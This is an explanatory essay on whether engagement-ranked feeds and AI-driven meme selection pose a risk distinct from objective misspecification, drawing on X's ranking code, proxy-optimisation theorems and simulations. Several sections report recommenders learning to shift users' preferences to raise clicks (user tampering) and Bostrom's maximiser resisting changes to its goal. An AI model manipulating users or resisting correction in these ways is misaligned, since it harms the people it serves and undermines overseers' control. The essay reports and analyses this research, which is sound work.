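# Are AI-driven attention and meme dynamics a separate risk from misspecified objectives?

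## Engagement ranking, memes and the paperclip maximiser

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items each user sees. Recommender systems fill the main feeds of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and X, and suggest films on Netflix and songs on Spotify. On social media, most of them rank items by expected engagement, which means measured user activity such as clicks, replies, shares and time spent. Many people now get their news, jokes and arguments through these feeds, and critics worry that ranking by engagement can change what a whole society believes and values. A similar worry applies to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because developers train them partly on whether users like their answers.

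The danger has two common explanations. The first is objective misspecification, which means giving an optimiser (a system that searches for whatever scores highest on some target) a target that omits or distorts part of what its designers want. The best-known illustration is the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that destroys everything of value in order to make paperclips. The second explanation is competition among ideas, in which those that are good at spreading crowd out the rest. This could happen even if nobody had set a bad target. A better target would cure the problem if misspecification fully explains it, but otherwise might leave much of the harm in place.

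### How ranking works

The large platforms rank posts in much the same way. Narayanan (2023) writes in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* that they mainly predict engagement, with many smaller adjustments. X's system is the easiest to examine in detail because the company has published parts of its code several times since 2023.

Running the best model on every post for every user would take far too long, so a faster, rougher step first gathers candidates. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced X's 2025 code and found that it gathers about 1,700 posts when a user opens the feed. Some come from accounts the user follows, and models of the user's interests pick the rest from accounts the user doesn't follow. Filters remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen and anything older than 48 hours.

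Next, a machine-learned model estimates how this user would respond to each candidate. In the 2025 code, it estimates the probability of 15 different actions for each post. In the documentation for its May 2026 release, X (2026) lists likes, replies, reposts, clicks, video views and "dwell" (lingering on a post), along with unfriendly actions such as muting or blocking the author. YouTube instead predicts how long the user will watch, with zero for a video the user would not click. Roughly speaking, all these estimates are based on how similar users responded to similar posts in the past.

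The system then multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = weight₁ × P(action₁) + weight₂ × P(action₂) + …

The company chooses the weights, and a weight can be negative, as X's are for blocks, mutes and reports. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, Twitter became the first major platform to publish such a formula in 2023. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) reports that a reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1.0 and a like 0.5, so one expected reply counted as much as 27 expected likes. Bekavac and Mayer found 30 ranking weights in the 2025 code, all set to zero by default, so outsiders could see which actions X predicted but not which ones it rewarded. X published weights again in August 2026, with the weight for a reply down to 5.0.

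The ranking system then adjusts the sum, for example by lowering the scores of posts from strangers and of repeated posts by one author. The feed shows the highest-scoring posts first, with advertisements in between.

The company trains the model on records of each like, reply and finished video, so what the feed shows now affects the model's later predictions. Posts that the system never shows produce no such records. A faster feedback loop runs within the life of a single post. Messing (2023), in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, noted that as a tweet collects responses, those responses come to dominate the model's predictions about it. Small differences can therefore grow. Narayanan suggests, as an illustration rather than a measurement, that a post only 10% more engaging than another might end up with a hundred times its reach.

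### Two posts, ranked by hand

Suppose the system has two candidates for a user called Maria, and only likes and replies count. A like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 20. All the numbers are invented.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Likes × 1 | Replies × 20 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: a friend's holiday photograph | 12% | 0.5% | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| B: a stranger's attack on cyclists | 4% | 2% | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.44 |

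The post attacking cyclists ranks first, with twice the photograph's score. Maria is three times as likely to like the photograph as the attack, and she is more likely to like the attack than to reply to it, but the weight on replies puts the attack first. If the company cuts that weight to 5, the photograph scores 0.145 and the attack 0.14, so the order flips even though Maria's tastes haven't changed. The two posts tie at a reply weight of about 5.3.

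The score also contains no information about why she would reply. Li and Gao class replies as thoughtful engagement, since a reply takes reading and writing while a like takes one click. Narayanan is more suspicious of replies. He thinks Facebook probably favoured divisive posts when it gave comments a very high weight, because starting a quarrel is a reliable way to get comments. Both could be right about different replies, but the probability of a reply doesn't distinguish thoughtful ones from quarrels.

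Changing the weights may also do less than the example suggests. Li and Gao rebuilt the 2023 ranking in a simulation based on tweets about the 2024 US election, and tried 2,083 different sets of weights. About 74% of them shifted exposure further towards low-credibility news sources, relative to high-credibility ones. Changing the form of the rule, which is also part of the ranking target, worked better. Li and Gao added a "gate" that holds a post back unless the model predicts enough replies and quotes. At its stricter settings, the gate cut the low-credibility share of exposure by about 8%. This evidence is limited because it comes from a simulation and only 2.2% of the tweets carried a credibility label.

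### Engagement as a proxy

Platform companies want advertising revenue, users who come back, and perhaps a healthy public life. They can't use these goals directly to choose which post to show one person at one moment, so they use engagement, such as replies, because every post produces some evidence of it straight away. Narayanan therefore calls engagement a proxy, a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of what people really want.

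Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a reliable guide once people make it a target. People then try to raise the number in any way they can, including ways that don't improve what it was meant to measure.

Until 2012 YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them. Clickbait thumbnails, many of them sexualised, became ubiquitous, so the company switched to ranking by watch time. In 2018 Facebook wanted more exchanges among friends and family, so its ranking formula weighted a reshare 30 times as heavily as a like. In 2019 the company realised that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and in 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5.

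### The paperclip maximiser

The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a far more extreme failure in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He imagines a superintelligence, which he defines as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field. Its well-meaning programmers mistakenly give it the top goal of manufacturing paperclips. It then turns the whole earth, and growing portions of space, into paperclip factories, though it bears people no malice. *Paperclip maximizer* (2022), an encyclopaedic entry on the thought experiment, explains that the example uses paperclips because nobody is likely to build such a machine and the goal carries little emotional weight.

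The paperclip story relies on a fixed goal. Bostrom argues that a system with a clear top goal judges every option by that goal, including the option of changing it. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips would expect a new goal to result in fewer of them, so it would resist any attempt to change its goal. He limits the argument to systems built around a definite goal and doubts that it applies to humans, who may have no single top goal.

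The paperclip maximiser thought experiment also assumes a very capable system. A weak maximiser would do little harm, and someone could switch it off. Bostrom supposes that the first superintelligence might have no rival, and could bring about almost any outcome and block anyone who tried to stop it.

The last part is resource-seeking, which explains why such an ordinary goal ends so badly. Matter, energy and computing power help with almost any goal, so a capable system would tend to acquire them whatever its goal. The LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer*, an article from an online community concerned with AI risk, gives the example of a machine that sets out to prove a mathematical conjecture and converts all available matter into computer processors. Goals that sound kinder have the same problem. A machine built to increase the number of smiles, as a proxy for happiness, might rearrange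 people's faces.

Today's recommender systems have a flawed target, as the paperclip maximiser does, but share little else with it. Their goals are technically easy to change, as the cuts at Facebook and X demonstrate. Resistance to changing them comes from the companies' business interests. In 2021 Facebook built a model to demote posts that users had judged "bad for the world"; it worked, but people opened the app less often, and the company deployed a weaker version. The systems' ability to predict what individual users will engage with is also modest. Narayanan wrote in 2023 that users on most platforms engaged with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and on TikTok with a little over 5%, although the systems were much better at identifying what would appeal to large groups. Ranking software also acquires no resources of its own. Anyone who calls engagement ranking a paperclip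 problem therefore has to mean only the wrong target, or explain how ranking systems would gain the maximiser's other traits.

Bostrom's paper also describes a less obvious failure that is closer to worries about culture. A superintelligence might bring about a "false utopia", a state of affairs that people today would judge desirable but in which things essential to human flourishing have been permanently lost.

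### Memes and the conditions of evolution

The biologist Richard Dawkins coined the word "meme" in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) for a unit of culture that passes from person to person by imitation, much as genes pass from parent to child. Ideas, phrases, practices and styles can all be memes, including recipes, ways of greeting people and the captioned pictures that now go by the name. Researchers also call memes cultural variants.

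Evolution, in the general sense, requires that items vary, that some variants leave more copies than others because of what they are like (differential spread), and that copies resemble their originals closely enough for the advantage to carry over (transmission). It does not require genes. For example, people tell a joke in several versions, retell the funnier ones more often, and keep the punchline each time.

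A selection pressure is anything that makes some variants spread more than others. Truth and usefulness can be selection pressures, and so can brevity, alarm and flattery. A meme can spread well without doing any good for the people who pass it on.

A ranked feed adds a selection pressure, possibly a strong one. Reach on social media is very unequal. In one dataset that Narayanan cites, fewer than 1 in 100,000 tweets got 1,000 retweets. He also simulated a post spreading through a network. Cutting the chance that users would see it by 10% hardly mattered, but a 20% cut reduced the post's reach tenfold. The exact figures depend on his simplified network, as he points out, but a small change in ranking can evidently determine whether a post spreads at all.

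For ranking to drive the evolution of memes, users also have to copy what they see, by reposting, imitating or repeating it. A video that ten million people watch but nobody copies has not reproduced as a meme.

### What would make the risk distinct

A catastrophic risk is a risk of mass death or permanent loss of human control. A societal risk is a risk of broad harm short of that. The paperclip story is catastrophic because it involves both mass death and permanent loss of control. A feed that made politics more hostile would do societal harm, but calling it a catastrophic risk would require a further argument. Slow changes can be catastrophic if they end in a loss of control that people cannot reverse.

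Societal harm can also be more than the sum of harms to individuals. Narayanan gives the example of science and journalism, which have developed their own ways of sorting good work from bad over a long time. He argues that feeds weaken these institutions by rewarding unrelated qualities, even if each reader enjoys the feed.

Whether this risk is distinct from objective misspecification depends on what "distinct" means. It could mean that the risk has a different cause. One test is to imagine a platform that gave each user exactly what the user would want on reflection. If the harm still arose, a wrong target for individual users could not be the whole cause. The test only works if the right target is defined narrowly, as it is here by what each user would want. If it is defined as "whatever is good for society in every respect", any harm counts as misspecification, and no risk could be separate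 from it.

It could also mean a different path to harm. In the paperclip story, one machine does the damage as it pursues its score. With memes, the damage would run through many people who copy, adapt and compete, with no single system carrying it out. The path also affects whether tests detect the harm. Platforms usually test a change by giving it to a random group of users and comparing them with everyone else, which assumes that one user's behaviour does not affect another's. Harm to a democracy reaches both groups, so the comparison can miss it.

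"Separate" could also mean that the risk needs a different remedy. The test is then whether a better target, such as one based on what users say they want, would end the harm. If it would not, people would have to act on something else, such as the speed of copying or the competition between platforms.

The answers can differ. Facebook's reshare weight looks like misspecification by cause, since engineers picked a number that rewarded the wrong thing. The path was less simple because publishers adapt to what ranking rewards. Narayanan quotes a former social media producer who described deliberately posting divisive items to draw comments. Facebook's remedy was to cut the reshare weight but keep the weight on comments high. Narayanan suspects that this fix backfired too, though he says nobody outside the company can be sure.

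## Formal models of a recommender with the wrong target

People who see engagement ranking as ordinary objective misspecification think that much of the harm from feeds has the same cause as the harm from Facebook's reshare weight. The target leaves out part of what the company wants, and as the system gets better at pursuing the target, it sacrifices more of what was left out. This explanation does not depend on ideas competing with each other. Several researchers have modeled it mathematically, showing which conditions must hold for the harm to follow.

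### Optimising part of what matters

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who relies on a machine to improve the world. The person values L attributes of the world and wants more of each. Increasing any attribute uses resources from a limited budget, so the person faces trade-offs. Each attribute also has a minimum level. The person can't write down everything they value, so they give the machine a proxy that counts only J of the attributes, where J < L. The machine then changes the world step by step, within the budget, to maximize the proxy.

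Their main example is a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four. Their squares can't add up to more than 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and the limited space on the screen. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard, so the designers put only revenue and quality into the proxy. As the machine optimises the proxy, true value rises for a while, levels off and then falls quickly. It ends below its starting level whichever two attributes the proxy contains.

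If no attribute can fall below zero, splitting the budget evenly gives each of the four attributes 5, for a total of 20. Putting the whole budget into revenue and quality gives those two about 7.1 each, for a total of about 14.1.

The same thing happens with two attributes. A feed has 10 units to divide between engagement (e) and well-being (w), and its true value is √e + √w. The square roots represent diminishing returns to each attribute. The company measures only engagement, so its proxy is √e.

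| Engagement e | Well-being w | Proxy √e | True value √e + √w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

Between 2 and 5 units of engagement, the proxy is a good guide to true value, because each extra unit of engagement adds more value than the lost unit of well-being takes away. Past 5 units, true value falls while the proxy keeps rising, and at 8 the whole gain in true value is gone. A company that checked its proxy early on, in the 2 to 5 range, would have found that it rose with true value, and might have trusted it for too long.

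Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it slightly, use the freed resources to increase an attribute in the proxy, and score higher. This result alone doesn't show that anyone is worse off, since the missing attributes might not matter much.

Their main theorem therefore gives two conditions under which optimising the proxy does serious harm, eventually pushing true utility below any given level. First, any large enough change to the world must be either infeasible or undesirable. (Mathematically, the set of feasible states with at least a given level of utility must be compact, for every level.) Steadily diminishing returns on every attribute are enough to ensure this, given some technical assumptions. Second, at least one attribute missing from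 the proxy must be able to fall far enough. A better algorithm doesn't help, because the theorem covers every way the machine could maximise the proxy.

### When proxy failure follows

The theorem's result depends heavily on how low the floors are. In the two-attribute example, a rule that kept well-being from dropping below 3 would stop the machine at 7 units of engagement. True value would then be 4.38, slightly higher than at the start. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth objects that the theorem shows only that optimisation would do harm if the floors were low, and they might not be.

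Neth also thinks the theorem's main condition is too strong, because it rules out any measure of value that limits how bad things can get. A feed could do harm even if the harm it can do is limited.

He replaces the condition with one he calls Actual Balance. It holds if some attribute missing from the proxy is above its minimum today, and if every feasible world with that attribute at its minimum would be worse than today's. Maximising the proxy must then eventually leave people worse off than they started, because it drives every missing attribute to its minimum. For a news feed, the missing attribute might be accuracy. The condition would hold if, as many people would accept, today's feed contains some accurate news and a feed with none would be worse, however engaging it was.

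The proxy can also be harmless. In one of Neth's examples, true value is x + 2y, the budget caps x + y at 5, and the proxy counts only y. Since y is worth twice as much as x per unit, spending the whole budget on y maximises both true value and the proxy. An engagement-maximising feed would likewise be harmless if well-being added little to the feed's value, or if whatever raised engagement also raised well-being.

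Even where Actual Balance holds, it guarantees harm only in the long run. It doesn't establish how quickly true value falls or whether a particular feed has passed its peak. The mathematics therefore supports only the claim that true value will fall if feeds omit something important and companies optimise them hard enough. Determining whether Facebook or TikTok has reached that point requires evidence about their feeds.

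Neth proposes two ways to measure the damage. Ideal proxy loss is the value of the best possible result minus the value of the result of maximising the proxy. In the two-attribute example, this is 4.47 − 3.16 = 1.31. Actual proxy loss is the value of the starting point minus the value of that same result, or 4.24 − 3.16 = 1.08. The ideal loss is also the most it would be worth giving up to find the true target and optimise that instead.

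One remedy is to keep changing the proxy, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show can work. At regular intervals, the person resets the proxy to cover the attributes that currently add the most value per unit of budget. If the machine wastes nothing and doesn't move too far between resets, each step is an improvement. Neth replies that the person would need to measure every attribute, and that anyone who could do that would have little need for a proxy. He prefers a cruder policy of stopping optimisation when things seem to be getting worse and then looking for a better proxy. This requires only a rough sense of whether things are improving.

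Facebook's cut to its reshare weight resembles Neth's policy. The company's decision to weaken its "bad for the world" model shows the policy's limits, because a company can notice a harm and still put engagement first. Neth acknowledges that institutions may have reasons to keep optimising a failing proxy, but he does not model them.

A proxy can also fail by including too much. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a machine that should pass through an intermediate state on its way to a goal. The goal carries a large reward, but after collecting it the machine must spend a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. If the proxy gives the intermediate state even a twentieth of the goal's reward, the machine can score more on average by staying there permanently. The example is abstract, but engagement is arguably such an intermediate state. People have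 to spend some time reading to learn anything, but a system rewarded for the time itself has little incentive to help them learn.

### Making users easier to predict

In these models the machine reallocates resources while people's values stay the same. A recommender might also raise its score by changing what its users want. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) that systems built to maximise clicks do this. Such a system gets more clicks from predictable users, because it can show them items they will almost certainly click on. Russell thinks that people with extreme political views are more predictable than moderates, so the system can get more clicks by making people more extreme. He wrote as if this were already happening, and listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

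Whether a system gains in this way depends on how far ahead its reward extends. In an invented example, a user clicks on 30% of the left-wing articles she sees and 10% of the right-wing ones, and each right-wing article annoys her enough to multiply her chance of clicking on left-wing articles by 1.2. A system rewarded only for the next click will always show her left-wing articles, and can expect 9 clicks from 30 recommendations. A system rewarded for total clicks can do better by showing her five right-wing articles first, which raises her click rate on left-wing articles to about 75% and the expected total to about 19.

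The manipulation increases total clicks only over a long enough horizon. With four recommendations to make, showing even one right-wing article at the start reduces total clicks, but with five it increases them slightly. A one-step predictor never gains from the manipulation, because the reward arrives before the change in the user has any effect. Russell's argument therefore doesn't apply to every system that maximises clicks. X's published formula, for example, contains no term for how the user might respond next month.

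A system with no incentive to change its users can still change them by accident, and training can reintroduce the incentive. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, study how this happens. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in the data it later receives. A news recommender can cause it by changing what its existing users like, or by driving some of them away so that the remaining audience is easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues call the incentive "hidden" if the algorithm behaves as if it weren't there.

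Krueger and colleagues' test is a simple game in which a program plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns it half a point more in the current round, while cooperating earns it a full point more in the next. A program trained only on immediate reward should always defect, and ordinary learning algorithms almost always did. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate. Each move was still rewarded immediately, but the selection favoured learners whose earlier moves had raised their later rewards. Even without this selection, Q-learning, a standard method that learns the value of each action by trial and error, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs.

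They next simulated a news site. They assumed that showing users an article increased their interest in its topic, and that users who disliked the top article became less likely to return. Population-based training improved the recommender's accuracy faster, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further. This extra drift occurred only with recommenders whose accuracy was above 60%. Moving the learners among different copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, worked well in the simple game but not on the simulated news site.

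Krueger and colleagues describe the problem as one of specification, because the performance measure specifies a goal but not the acceptable means of reaching it. Yet their results are some evidence against the idea that a better target is the only solution, because the behaviour differed with and without population-based training even though the target was the same. Companies may run a similar selection process when they test several versions of a feed for weeks and keep the one with the most engagement. Krueger and colleagues didn't study that case, but it means that a system whose ranking code predicts only one step ahead could still have a long horizon as a whole.

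### User tampering and preference shifts

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. A recommender trained this way has the long horizon that Russell's argument depends on. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) describe the danger with a causal diagram. One path, which the designers intend, runs from a recommendation to a click to a reward. Another runs from the recommendation to the user's opinions, then to later clicks and a reward. They call it user tampering when the system learns to use this longer path. Their test is whether the system ever makes a recommendation it would not have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on users' preferences.

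A recommender that changes its users to meet its target is closer to the paperclip maximiser than one that only has the wrong target. Changing users becomes a step towards its goal, much as acquiring matter and energy does in Bostrom's story. Because the recommender changes the user rather than its own scoring rule, several fixes that researchers have proposed for machines that interfere with their scoring rules don't apply.

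Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated five users, from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing, and a recommender that showed each of them 30 articles from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. They assumed that articles from the opposing side make people more committed to their own, as some research on social media suggests. A Q-learning program learned a three-stage strategy for the partisan users. It identified the user's side in roughly the first quarter of the session, then showed mostly articles from the opposing side, although few of them got clicks. In the second half, it collected clicks from a user who had become more partisan. The centrist user's preferences could not be shifted this way, and the program recommended articles that matched them.

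Kasirzadeh and Evans also tested a crude recommender that chose sources at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever had done best. It earned a similar total reward without a strategy of polarising people. They find this alarming, because their main program kept learning to tamper even though a harmless policy was nearly as good. But the result also means that tampering brought little extra reward, and an advantage that small might be hard to find among millions of unpredictable people. They call their simulation highly abstract, and say it shows that tampering is possible rather than what it would look like on a real platform.

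Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated something closer to Russell's claim about predictability. Their simulated users chose less randomly when they held certain preferences, so a recommender could increase engagement by moving them towards those preferences. The researchers compared a short-sighted recommender with one trained by reinforcement learning on long-term engagement. They also estimated how engaging each user's chosen items would have been under the user's initial preferences and under the preferences the user would have developed by seeing random items. Low scores on these measures suggest that the recommender has changed the user's preferences a great deal.

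| Recommender | Engagement | Judged by starting preferences | Judged by preferences under random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for shifts | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement and gathered its users around a single set of preferences. The short-sighted one pushed users in the same direction, but less strongly. Adding both measures to the target largely removed the problem, which supports the view that the original target caused it. The change also reduced the long-term recommender's engagement by about 30%, to below the short-sighted recommender's level, a loss large enough for a company funded by advertising to notice.

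Carroll and colleagues also showed that a model trained on past choices could predict how preferences would shift under a new recommender, so a company could in principle check for such shifts before deployment. But the prediction relies on knowing roughly how users choose among items, and the researchers deliberately built an environment in which manipulation would benefit the recommender. They wrote in 2022 that the extent of manipulative influence in practice "has yet to be measured". A press summary from CITRIS, a research institute at the University of California, said less carefully that the study "revealed that certain recommender systems try to manipulate user preferences", although both the recommenders and the users were simulated.

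None of these three studies measured a deployed system. By 2021 some readers of Russell's book were asking for evidence that the shifts he described had happened. They accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would learn to change people, but doubted that current ones could. Changing someone's behaviour to predict it better is hard, and the gain may be tiny compared with random noise and with the gain from showing people what they already like. Clicks can also rise without any change in what people want. For example, a user who discovers a new YouTube channel and returns for the next video may have the same tastes as before.

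Reinforcement learning was in commercial use by then. Facebook had experimented with it for notifications in 2018, and Kasirzadeh and Evans cite the company's use of it as a reason for urgency. Such use makes the incentive more plausible, but it doesn't show that the system learned to change anyone's preferences, or even that it outperformed a one-step method. A convincing test would randomly assign real users to recommenders that optimize over long or short horizons, and measure their preferences outside the feed.

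### Users who click against their own wishes

In the simulations of tampering, a click counts as evidence of what the user wants at that moment. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan drop this assumption in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). People often do things on impulse that they don't really want to do, and many regret the time they spend on social media. In the model, the platform wants to make its users better off but can observe only their engagement, so it can pick the wrong target without being greedy or trying to change its users.

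The model splits each user into a reflective part, which decides whether to start using the platform, and an impulsive part, which decides how long to stay. A user can therefore have a long session and get very little from it. Making the feed more tempting can also raise engagement steadily until users abruptly quit, because the impulsive part stays longer and longer until the reflective part concludes that opening the app isn't worth it. A company that tracks only session length might see its best results just before its users leave.

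In this model, some changes to the content make people both happier and more engaged, while others raise engagement but make people less happy. A platform can't tell from engagement alone which kind of change it has made, and researchers have had to run field experiments to find out whether people want what they click on. Anwar and Hardt have also modelled the gap between temptation and long-term interest. According to *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026), they show that a recommender can exploit this gap by steering users towards options with high engagement and low satisfaction.

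Users might try to correct the system themselves by refusing to engage with things they don't value. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, calculates how much foresight this takes. Each user in the model can get either a tempting item, which holds their attention for longer, or a better item, which gives them more value. Turning down the tempting item costs the user a little now but teaches the algorithm to offer better ones later. In the hardest case, most other users' behaviour pulls the algorithm towards the tempting item. Refusing is then worthwhile only if the user looks ahead by more than

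value of better item ÷ (value of better item − value of tempting item)

interactions. If the better item is worth 10 and the tempting one 8, the user has to look more than five interactions ahead. If the tempting item is worth 9, the figure doubles to ten. The burden is therefore heaviest when the tempting item is almost as good as the better one. Users who don't look far enough ahead engage fully with the tempting item, and the algorithm goes on offering it.

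A small design change can help. Shirali adds a button that takes a little effort to press and gives the user no benefit, so pressing it is a believable sign of disinterest. In the case with values of 10 and 8, if the tempting item holds attention for twice as long and the effort of pressing the button subtracts 1 from the value the user gets, the required foresight falls from 5 interactions to 3.5. The button gives the algorithm better information about the user but leaves its goal unchanged. This remedy assumes that the algorithm already has an accurate model of how each type of user behaves, and that users know what each item is worth to them.

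Groups of users can also try to steer a recommender. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) models a group whose members agree to give high ratings to items they would otherwise have left unrated. A platform that measures success by total engagement does better under this scheme than under honest ratings, because the extra ratings count as engagement. The platform therefore has no reason to resist the group, even though the ratings have become less truthful.

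Shirali's model contains only users and a platform. Shirali points out that real platforms also have content creators, who may focus on whatever kinds of post the ranking favours.

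## The argument from selection among ideas

The misspecification models all include a machine that pursues a target somebody gave it. The argument from selection requires only that people or programs copy some ideas more often than others.

### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose that a feed always holds the same number of posts, because people have limited attention, and that new copies replace the old posts in each cycle. One version of a joke starts with 1% of the posts, and people copy it 1.1 times as often as its rivals. The ratio of its posts to all the others starts at 1 to 99, and each cycle multiplies that ratio by the relative copying rate, w. After n cycles,

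ratio = (1/99) × wⁿ

The joke fills half the feed when the ratio reaches 1, which takes ln 99 ÷ ln w cycles.

| Relative copying rate w | Share after 10 cycles | Share after 24 cycles | Share after 48 cycles | Cycles to reach half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 1.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% | 462 |
| 1.1 | 2.6% | 9.0% | 49.5% | 48 |
| 1.5 | 36.8% | 99.4% | almost 100% | 11 |

A 10% advantage is easy to miss at first. The joke takes 24 cycles to grow from 1% to 9% of the feed, but only another 24 to reach half.

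The copying rate combines all the selection pressures on a meme, including ranking. A badly chosen ranking target can therefore raise this rate for harmful posts, but the other pressures would remain even with a better target.

With real memes, an advantage may fade as people tire of the joke, and copies contain mistakes. If people garble a tenth of the copies beyond recognition, the joke's ratio is multiplied by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99 each cycle while it is rare, so it slowly dies out. A small advantage therefore matters only when copying is accurate.

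### Changing what spreads, and how fast

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) apply this kind of evolutionary reasoning to AI in *Gradual Disempowerment*. The title refers to humans gradually losing influence over the economy, the state and culture, without a takeover. The chapter on culture gives no numbers, so the figures here are only illustrative.

Kulveit and colleagues note that ideas have always needed people to remember and repeat them. Some ideas, such as recipes and ways of settling disputes, spread because they helped the communities that held them. Others exploited human weaknesses, but the damage was limited because communities with very destructive ideas tended to lose out to their neighbours, and the ideas disappeared with them. The printing press and the video camera changed how culture spread, but people still had to take part. AI could eventually replace people in creating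 culture, choosing what to pass on, and even consuming it.

People might welcome this at each step. AI companions offer patience and affection that many people can't easily get from others, and AI-made songs and stories are cheap and personal. Once much of social life happens through AI, people who refuse to use it miss out.

Kulveit and colleagues then make two claims. The first is that AI changes which ideas are selected. Systems that write, summarise and recommend may favour ideas that are easy for AI to process and repeat, or that benefit AI systems. Their early example is "Sydney", a volatile persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that other companies' models could later reproduce with little prompting.

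In the arithmetic, this claim is about w. Suppose that people copy a variant 0.95 times as often as its rivals, so that on their own they would let it slowly vanish, while AI systems copy it 1.3 times as often. Once AI systems do more than a seventh of all the copying, the overall rate passes 1 and the variant spreads, so AI has changed which idea wins. If they do half, the rate is 1.125, and the variant grows from 1% to half the feed in about 39 cycles.

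The other claim is that AI speeds selection up. Kulveit and colleagues consider this a distinct risk, which would exist even if human tastes still decided what spread. Shorter cycles don't change the winner, but they leave people less time to respond. Suppose a society needs two years to recognise a harmful idea and build up resistance to it. If the idea has a 10% advantage per cycle, by then it makes up 9% of the feed with monthly cycles and more than 99% with weekly cycles.

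The two claims are harder to separate in practice, because AI can generate and test far more variants than people can. The best of a million slogans will probably be catchier than the best of ten, so this kind of speed raises w as well as shortening the cycle. The distinction still matters for remedies, because slowing down sharing would help against short cycles but would only delay an idea that spreads because machines favour it.

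Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome that isn't obviously terrible, in which human culture might flourish while its influence shrinks. They say this has happened to many Indigenous cultures in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than before but live in states that other cultures dominate. In the extreme outcome, machines create culture mainly for one another, and ideologies can become more harmful to people than any that depended on human followers.

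### The Xhosa cattle-killing

In 1856 Nongqawuse, a young Xhosa woman in what is now South Africa, reported a message from the spirits of the dead that the whole nation would rise again if people slaughtered all their cattle and stopped growing crops. *The Central Beliefs of the Xhosa Cattle-Killing* (Peires, 1987) estimates that about 85% of Xhosa men obeyed over the next thirteen months. They killed an estimated 400,000 cattle. About 40,000 people starved, at least another 40,000 left home to look for food, and the Xhosa lost almost all their remaining land.

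Jan Kulveit, who was lead author on *Gradual Disempowerment*, returns to this episode in *Why You Don't Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*. He writes that nobody believes the prophecy today because it destroyed the community that carried it. An idea that kills its carriers stops spreading, a limit he calls a floor. The harmful ideologies that last tend to harm mainly outsiders.

People rarely notice the floor because they have never seen culture without it. Kulveit's example is cake recipes. They vary in taste, ingredients and how well the cake photographs, but no popular recipe is millions of words long or kills the cook.

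An idea's copying rate evidently depends on circumstances as well as on the idea. Lungsickness, a cattle disease, had reached the Xhosa by early 1855, and Peires considers the epidemic a necessary cause of the cattle-killing movement. One chief lost 2,400 of his 2,500 cattle to the disease. At least five prophets were active in the affected areas in 1855, and people were already hearing orders to kill their cattle and stop planting. Many owners had begun slaughtering herds that they expected to lose anyway. Yet lungsickness spread across Africa without causing a similar movement anywhere else. Peires thinks it did so among the Xhosa because a long series of military defeats and expulsions had left their society battered and divided.

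The floor also did nothing for the people who starved, because most of the population had accepted the prophecy before its failure became undeniable. It could protect only later generations and other communities, who could see what had happened. One commenter on Kulveit's essay adds that a belief can escape this check if the whole world adopts it at once, or if it causes no immediate harm.

### When harm stops limiting spread

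The floor resembles a trade-off in epidemiology between virulence, the harm a pathogen does to its host, and transmission. A pathogen that kills very quickly has little time to infect anyone else. The same trade-off can be written as a simple model of ideas. Let v be the rate at which an idea removes its carriers by killing or ruining them, and let μ be the rate at which carriers drop it for other reasons. Suppose that more harmful ideas also spread faster, perhaps because they demand more devotion, but with diminishing returns. A carrier then passes the idea on at a rate of b√v, where b is a constant, and remains a carrier for an average time of 1/(μ + v). The number of new carriers that each carrier produces is

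spread = b√v ÷ (μ + v)

An idea dies out if this number is below 1. With μ = 1 and b = 4, the results are:

| Harm to carriers v | Spread |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.60 |
| 1 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 1.60 |
| 16 | 0.94 |

Spread peaks when an idea's harm, v, equals μ, which is 1 here. Selection therefore favours ideas that do some harm but works against ideas that do much more. An idea with a harm above about 14 can't sustain itself.

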